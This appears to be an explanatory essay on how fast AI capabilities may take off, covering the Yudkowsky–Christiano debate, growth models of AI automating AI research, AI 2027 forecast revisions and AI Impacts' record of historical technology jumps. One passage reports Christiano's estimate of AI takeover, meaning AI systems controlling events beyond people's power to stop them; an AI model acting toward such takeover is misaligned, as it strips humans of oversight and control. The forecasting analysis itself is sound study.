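In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to specify where they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected growth to continue at something like 5 percent a year until a sudden catastrophe, while Christiano expected world output to double over four years first. At 5 percent a year, output would rise by only 22 percent in four years. Christiano put the chance of a scenario as extreme as Yudkowsky's at 10 to 20 percent.

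Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's premise that a weaker system will come first by saying that such statements often turn out to be true but unhelpful. An almost self-sustaining reactor did exist before the first self-sustaining one, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers did build prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Historians can always find forerunners, but these may not have given people at the time a useful product or a warning.

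Much of the argument concerned fields that attract a lot of money and people. Christiano held that many people work on anything obviously valuable, and that progress in such fields is mostly gradual. He argued that if hidden thresholds were common, they should also show up in rockets, solar panels and semiconductors. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception should therefore give a specific reason, as physicists could have done for nuclear weapons.

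One difficulty with Christiano's rule is deciding what counts as a field. Many people were working on flight before the Wright brothers, if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. After a jump in AI, a defender of the rule could always say that the winning technique had been an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In an important area, people notice it and invest heavily before it catches up, so observers see two curves approaching each other. He accepted that a private project might put in some 20 person-years before announcing anything, so that its result looked like a jump to outsiders, but he thought this was becoming rarer.

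Crowding makes progress smoother when a field advances through many separate discoveries. It has less of this effect when one discovery matters more than all the others, because extra researchers may find it sooner without breaking it into smaller steps. Christiano's rule is a good reason to consider jumps unlikely in a field as large as AI, but it can't rule them out because it depends on the size of the remaining discoveries, which nobody knows.

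Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets because their forecasts differ most at the end, and both could expect AI to improve and earn money before then. Yudkowsky's theory implies that some trends will break but not which ones or when, and nobody could collect on a bet if the catastrophe he expects happened. They did give probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one, though it is better evidence about how fast AI would learn mathematics than about how sudden takeoff will be.

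### What the early investment in AI proves

The main objection to the jump view comes from AI's commercial history. If useful systems come before transformative ones, companies should earn money from them and invest heavily in the next generation, and they have done so on an enormous scale. The classic picture of a sudden takeoff, in which a small team's system appears almost from nowhere in a world AI has barely touched, gave no reason to expect this. Yudkowsky in particular had predicted that AI would have little economic effect before takeoff.

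In another comment on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt estimated that this evidence favours a slower takeoff by roughly two to one. That would be the right ratio if heavy investment was almost certain on the gradual view and about as likely as not on the jump view. A two-to-one ratio halves the odds of a jump, so an undecided planner who had thought a sudden takeoff 50 percent likely should go down to 33 percent. Someone who had started at 90 percent should still be at 82, and someone at 99 should still be at 98. Greenblatt also concluded that the evidence makes little difference to people who were already very confident.

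Byrnes replies that the decisive method has not been discovered yet. He considers language models a different technology, whose gradual progress and large revenues are little evidence of what will happen once someone finds that method. This position is consistent, but almost nothing that could be observed before the jump would count against it. The one clear test he offers is whether language models reach superintelligence, which he says they never will.

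The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, made with the help of AI, has weakened part of Byrnes's case. He had cited this famous mathematical problem, which had been open since 1859 and carried a million-dollar prize, to show that money and fame don't guarantee a quick discovery. The example still supports that point. But he had also expected language models to remain research aids in the same category as Google or programming tools. If today's kind of AI can help solve problems that hard, it may also help find the new learning method. Byrnes considered that possibility and said it would hardly matter to him, because the danger begins after the discovery, whoever makes it.

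The reply also creates a problem for anyone who wants to make the jump their baseline. As another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out, the success of language models is the main reason many people expect AGI soon. Without that evidence, there is less reason to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years, given how long neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's method. A partial answer, from a third comment, is that computing has only recently become cheap enough for many groups to run experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's learning.

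Greenblatt thought more modest jumps were more likely than Byrnes's scenario. He gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He put the chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of AI progress at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any time before extremely capable superintelligence. A jump of that size would not require a new theory of the brain. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated the possibility of such a jump.

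## The view that rapid but continuous acceleration should be the baseline

Planners can run out of time even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly. Those who expect rapid but continuous progress don't have to assume a hidden threshold or an undiscovered method.

People who hold this view mainly point to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

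### The arithmetic of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when a model can reach the same ability with half the training compute. Let R be research effort. Then:

growth of A per month = constant × A^(1−b) × R^l

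The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and l measures how much extra effort adds. If R stays fixed, each doubling of A takes 2^b times as long as the last. New ideas have become harder to find in farming and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

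growth of A per month = constant × A^(1−b+l)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(l−b). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(l−b), and the doubling time changes by the inverse:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(b−l)

If l equals b, the doublings keep a constant pace. If l is smaller, they slow down, and if it is larger, they speed up. Suppose b is 1, l is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes about 71 percent as long as the one before:

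| Doubling | Months it takes | Total months | Level of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 13.2 | 8 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 15.4 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 16.9 | 32 |
| 10th | 0.3 | 19.8 | 1,024 |

However many doublings there are, their times add up to less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months, so in the idealised model A passes every finite level before month 21.

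At the old rate of one doubling every six months, the thousandfold gain would have taken five years. Yet the curve has no break, and anyone who knew b and l could have drawn it in advance. Most of the difficulty for planners comes near the end. If a six-month safety review begins in month 12, when A is about 6, A will be about 68 when the review ends. At the original pace, A would only have doubled in that time.

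By AI Impacts' measure, the curve is just over three years ahead of the old trend when A reaches 1,024. It would need about 24 doublings to get ten years ahead, the threshold for a substantial jump.

These numbers are generous. An l of 1.5 means doubling research effort nearly triples its results, although extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Halving b to 0.5 and l to 0.75 keeps their ratio the same and still produces acceleration, but the doublings then take about 38 months in total. If b is 1 and l is only 0.7, progress slows, and the tenth doubling takes more than three years.

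### What stops the acceleration

Nothing real becomes infinite in 20 months, so at least one assumption must fail before then. One of the assumptions is that every improvement speeds up research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay before greater capability speeds up research, and allows progress to become harder near the research frontier.

Training is an obvious source of delay. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, but the fourth doubling in the example takes only two months. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first three doublings would still take 13 months, but the next seven would take 21 months instead of under seven. The thousandfold gain would arrive after 34 months, and progress would settle at twice its original pace. Companies can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving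 a model after its main training run, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it isn't clear how far either method can go.

The derivation also assumes that AI can do every research task. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and nothing else can proceed while they do it, even infinitely fast AI would make research only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software improvements that get more research out of each chip from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. When tasks are complements, as the paper's model assumes, the remaining human work limits the gains from efficiency alone. Cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth would raise the maximum speedup in this example from ten to twenty.

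Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In programming and mathematics, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results quickly. AI research partly shares this advantage, since agents can make a change and test whether it helps. Biologists often have to wait for slower and noisier results from the physical world.

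### The compute-bottleneck objection

The most disputed limit is computing power for experiments. A software loop adds AI researchers but no chips, so the new researchers may lack the chips to test their ideas.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research output, with compute K and labour L weighted equally, is:

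output = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose AI increases labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same. The effect on output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Output rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, but doesn't quite double if σ is 0.5. The gain shrinks towards nothing as σ approaches zero.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reaches opposite answers with two versions of its model. In the baseline version, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI could accelerate. The alternative version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Its estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is close to zero, so limited compute could prevent the acceleration.

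A hypothetical company illustrates why that assumption matters. Each year it sets aside enough compute for experiments to do ten full training runs. If a useful test needs a hundredth of the compute of a full run, the company can run 1,000 tests a year, whether a thousand people or a million AI systems propose them.

One reply is that researchers can learn about large models from much smaller ones. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small scales already work, and that further research might improve them. AI could also choose more promising experiments. But a one-time improvement in these choices would raise the pace only once. For the acceleration to continue, each generation of AI would have to choose better than the last, or get the same information from tests that use less compute. Nobody has shown that this would happen at frontier scale, and Whitfill and Wu had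 only limited data on research compute and wages.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Researchers often summarise the two exponents as r = l/b, the returns to research effort. Once AI has fully automated the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and no other bottleneck intervenes. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, derived from historical data on three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The worked example has an r of 1.5 and reaches ten times its original pace after 18 months.

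Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, even though people still do part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9 percent per point. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9 percent per point, compared with a factor of four at 15 percent.

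These findings are compatible, because a loop that is too weak today could sustain itself once AI does nearly all the work. Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that the gain per point has been rising. But their 9 percent figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too favourable. Whitfill worked on all three sets of estimates, so they are not fully independent.

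The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply only about 1.7 times. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

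### Davidson's model and a century in a few years

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to turn this kind of reasoning into a forecast. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. Crossing that gap would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold.

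He expected growth to speed up during takeoff as investment rose and AI took over research tasks. He thought AI would make AI research roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, and would speed it up further after that. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

The gap might also be much smaller than 10,000. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs roughly ten times as much training compute if its data grow in proportion. If a tenfold increase were enough, even tenfold annual growth would complete the takeoff in a year. Ruling out jumps lowered Davidson's estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year from 25 percent to about 15 percent.

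These estimates date from 2023. Davidson's central guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. When he tried 10^31 instead, the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from 25 to 40 percent. In his model, earlier arrival goes with faster takeoff, so a planner who assumes an earlier date should usually plan for a shorter takeoff too. But Davidson expected deployment to lag behind capability. Even with AI that people could trust, he thought deployment might take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent.

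William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extended the argument beyond AI research in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI capable of accelerating research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on matters such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought people could not always leave these decisions to later AI systems.

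A century of progress in a few years would require more than a feedback loop in AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because people would still have to run physical experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI learns to automate coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast includes a small chance of very long delays. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion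 had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing.

The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts several times. It uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than do without it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
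- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first major revision of the forecasts, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automation was complete. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change as a delayed "doom timeline", with superintelligence now expected in 2034.

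The dates soon began to move back:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. He lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

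By August the group preferred a different method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates with a calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be unaided, a gain of 1. He expected this gain to double every five months, and assumed that an Automated Coder would make programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August, the same calculation gives May 2029. A large error in the starting point moves the date by only a year, but the result depends heavily on the gain doubling steadily.

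The August model also accounted for the need to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from better software. That change reduced the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, but the forecasts shortened again three months later.

In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development.

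Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, so his forecast moved by about three years in one update. The group had lengthened its forecasts in December because it expected less help from AI before full automation, then shortened them in November because METR's figure implied much more of it.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027, but it was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speedup in May 2026. Extrapolating programmers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The most informative check was a linear extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration and still gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, so the forecast for that milestone doesn't depend entirely on a stronger feedback loop. But several of these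 methods rely on data about Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect all of those methods.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step from the second milestone to the third. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and an AI that excels at it may still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. This objection is much stronger against the 35 to 65 percent figure than against the prediction of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

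Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges the forecasts with records of real work. It reports that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. This casts doubt on forecasts that, like the April update, rest on benchmark task lengths. It is weaker evidence against forecasts that start from the speed of research itself.

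### Other forecasts from November 2026

In his November lectures, Christiano describes a danger almost as near. He and Wiblin report a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would control events on Earth and people could not stop them. He sees meaningful risk even within six to twelve months. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the odds of a takeover at roughly even, though he says that no quantitative model supports an exact number.

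*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's capability forecast, which gives a one in three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is close to the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, although the two milestones differ.

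Christiano argues partly from mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI produced more advances in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and faces more compute bottlenecks, but it also attracts more attention and money. The comparison is good evidence that AI can supply research ideas, but it doesn't resolve the compute objection, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a model.

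Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, also changed his mind that month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

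The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records that Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They agreed that these probabilities were not hugely different and that either called for a serious plan. Their forecasts for 2027 differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

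## How often past technologies have jumped

All three views rely on some belief about how technologies normally progress. The largest attempt to check such beliefs against history is AI Impacts' search for past jumps, which ran from 2015 to 2020. Its main authors included Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo. DeepMind's evidence that large jumps are rare comes from this search.

### How the researchers looked for jumps

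AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then looked for records of progress. If someone told them that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might look up the strength of hooks, the yearly cost of hooks, or the number of fish that one hook could catch. Their choice of measure often depended on which data they could find, and they never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

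They tested a record only if there were at least two earlier ones for comparison. They calculated the earlier rate of progress as the average rate between the first and last records of whatever period looked like a single trend. If they knew only that an advance had happened between 2010 and 2015, they entered it at 2015, which can make several small steps look like one big one.

A jump could be large, meaning a century or more of progress, without being robust. The printing press put western European book production more than a century ahead of the trend, but the data have only one point every 50 or 100 years, and they show gains nearly as far ahead of the trend in centuries before printing.

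### The results

The full dataset covers 38 trends, although Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also gives the number as 37. Ten events caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | 4.8 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 32 |
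| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | 6 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | about 130 | 1.9 |
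| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | 2,400 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | 35 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | 2.7 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Five were robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and the other 48 occurred in trends too unclear for the jump to be remarkable.

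Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress and occurred at a rate of 0.1 percent a year. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than expected but still not very common.

### A new kind of superconductor

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next six decades, they found materials that raised the record to about 23 kelvin. A 1957 theory explained how superconductors worked, and physicists took it to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

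In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. This was unexpected under existing theory, but only 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year, a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. The record temperature had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, so the extra 58 kelvin equalled about 141 years of progress. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a jump of 140 years.

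A year before the jump, the 1986 discovery showed physicists that the supposed limit was wrong, but they had no way to tell how far the next material would exceed it. Progress stayed fast after the jump, at about 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace found this pattern in many of the 38 trends. Fifteen had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a planner who sees a jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards rather than expect the old trend to resume.

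### One very large ship

The *Great Eastern* was the project of the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the ship had several innovations, including a double iron hull divided into watertight compartments. But its size may have been a bad business decision.

AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships. Their cargo capacity, by the measure of the time, grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, about six times the 1855 figure. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the ship was about 416 years ahead of the trend.

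The size of the jump depends heavily on the measure. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* independently examined the same ship's length, 211 metres, and found a jump of only about 40 years. The hyperbolic trend that shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years reaches infinite size in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been much further ahead of it.

The company expected the ship's voyage to America to earn $700,000, but it earned $120,000. Nobody built a longer ship for more than forty years, so the *Great Eastern*, unlike the superconductor, did not start a period of faster progress. A rival could not have predicted this jump from the record of earlier ships and would have had to watch Brunel's shipyard and backers.

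### What the jumps have in common

Of the dataset's 88 jumps, 73 occurred in 16 trends that measured what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful characteristics that aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship (one event can cause jumps in several trends). Six other trends measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They contained two jumps, neither of them large. If these six had been as likely to contain a large jump as trends in the dataset as a whole, the chance of finding none would have been about 5 percent. This suggests that large jumps are less common in measures closer to a product's purpose, but six trends is a very small sample.

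One possible explanation is that a measure can jump easily when nobody has been trying to improve it. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, but Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and had no particular interest in altitude. AI Impacts gives an extreme example, the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might soar if one rich person took an interest. Grace left open whether trends jump less when people work harder on them directly. If they do, the data support Christiano's argument that AI's usefulness should improve smoothly.

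Several other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster after 1903, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, the record rose to four times the speed of the fastest liner, because it reflected 16 years of improvements in aeroplane speed. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean.

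The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this. The ten events are also less independent than they look, because four of them set records for crossing the Atlantic.

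### Why the sample exaggerates

AI Impacts investigated these trends because someone suspected they contained jumps, so the 32 percent figure is not an estimate of the share of all technologies that jump. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound, but even that bound is uncertain, because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, seemed to have made a big jump, including aviation, radar, aluminium production and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

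AI Impacts' standard is stricter, so Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would meet it, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8 percent. This guess has some support from AI Impacts' own study of eight of the 50 technologies, nearly all of which Sempere had marked as plausibly big jumps. It found jumps in three of them, all large and robust. But with only four cases, the true share could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percent, even if every judgement was correct.

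Critics objected that one entry on the list, "the history of robotics", covers many separate technologies, so a jump somewhere in it is little evidence about any one of them. They also questioned whether some of the twelve were sudden improvements in what people could do. People used far more petroleum after about 1850, but that doesn't prove that their ability to heat a home suddenly improved. The MOSFET, the kind of transistor in modern chips, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate after its invention.

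Sempere objected, conversely, that AI Impacts' test for robustness can exclude real jumps that left poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. The objections to Sempere's list seem stronger, because they concern whether anything jumped at all. So 24 percent looks too high, while 8 percent remains a reasonable starting point.

### From a share of technologies to a yearly chance

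A planner needs to know how likely a jump is in the next few years, which is a different matter from whether a technology ever jumps. The simplest conversion is:

chance per year = share of technologies that ever jump ÷ average wait in years

For each technology, Sempere counted the years before a jump, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever came later. The count left out printing, which jumped long before 1750. The average was 88 years. Dividing 8 percent by 88 gives about 0.09 percent a year, or 0.9 percent over a decade.

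This calculation makes four assumptions:

- AI is a typical member of the list.
- Its jump, if it has one, is still to come.
- A technology that will jump is equally likely to do so in any year of its wait.
- The amount of investment makes no difference.

The starting date also matters a great deal. If the count starts from the first mention of each technology, which for some was thousands of years ago, the average wait is 1,055 years and the yearly chance falls to 0.008 percent.

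The assumption about investment is especially doubtful for AI. Suppose that heavy investment occurs in only a tenth of a technology's years, but half of all jumps happen then. A jump is then five times as likely in a year of heavy investment as in an average year. If 80 percent of jumps happen in the busiest 5 percent of years, it is 16 times as likely. These proportions are invented, but they show how far the answer can move:

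| Assumptions | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% ever jump, 1,055-year wait | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 8% ever jump, 88-year wait | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 24% ever jump, 88-year wait | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 8%, 88 years, half of jumps in the busiest 10% of years | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| 8%, 88 years, 80% of jumps in the busiest 5% of years | 1.5% | 14% |

The last two rows assume that heavy investment continues for the whole decade. But if Christiano is right that crowded fields progress more smoothly, years of heavy investment should have fewer jumps than average, and the chance would be below 0.09 percent. Sempere's own estimate for AI was higher, at 0.6 percent a year. It combines a 30 percent chance that AI ever has a large, robust jump with a 2 percent chance each year if it does. Sempere called this estimate an unprincipled adjustment.

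Another difficulty is that these rates count jumps worth a century of progress, mostly in slow trends. The George Washington Bridge qualified although its span was less than twice the previous record. An AI system that beat its predicted level by the same multiple would be only about six months ahead on the trend in software abilities, which doubles every seven months. The superconductor's multiple would put it ten months ahead, and the *Great Eastern*'s a year and a half. Even the largest multiple in the table equals less than seven years of progress on that trend, so none of the ten would count as a substantial jump in AI.

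Yet seven of the ten multiples would put AI at least a year ahead of its trend. To estimate how often jumps of a year or two occur, researchers would need to know the sizes of both large and small steps in a typical trend. Grace lists this among the questions the project left open.

### Grace's review of reasons to think AI is different

The historical rate would matter less if AI were especially prone to sudden jumps. Grace reviewed eleven arguments that it is, in work AI Impacts first published in February 2018. Grace found none of them convincing but treated the question as open.

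Two of the arguments are about brains. One is the comparison with chimpanzees, which Grace answers much as Christiano does. The other is that a modest increase in brain size seems to have made people far more capable, so extra hardware might do the same for AI. But if hardware brings such large gains, developers should already be using a lot of it by the time AI approaches human level.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which someone could discover in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. It would take the argument more seriously if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps unusually often.

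Two more arguments for a jump are that a company with one AGI can quickly run many copies of it, and that the computers used to develop it could run a vast number. The reply is that millions of people can also install a new audio player at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore magnify a jump only after something else has caused it.

A threshold in usefulness might also turn steady technical progress into a sudden gain in value. Grace imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. This is a good reply about economic value, but the guns would still suddenly become more dangerous. In a related argument,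 the threshold is human ability. Grace doubts that this is a single point, because people differ in skill and AI will overtake them at different times on different tasks.

AI might also have to become superhuman at some skills before it can replace a person at all. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use, for example, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. People can often use the stronger skill earlier, as drivers already do with computer navigation, but not when it can't be separated from the rest of the task. A computer's fast reactions are little help to a driver who still has to steer.

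A new technology may also start at a high level on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. Grace replies that if the measure were important, people would already have been making progress on some broader version of it, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and the jump would have to appear in that broader measure too. Grace knew of no important technology that had started high in this way.

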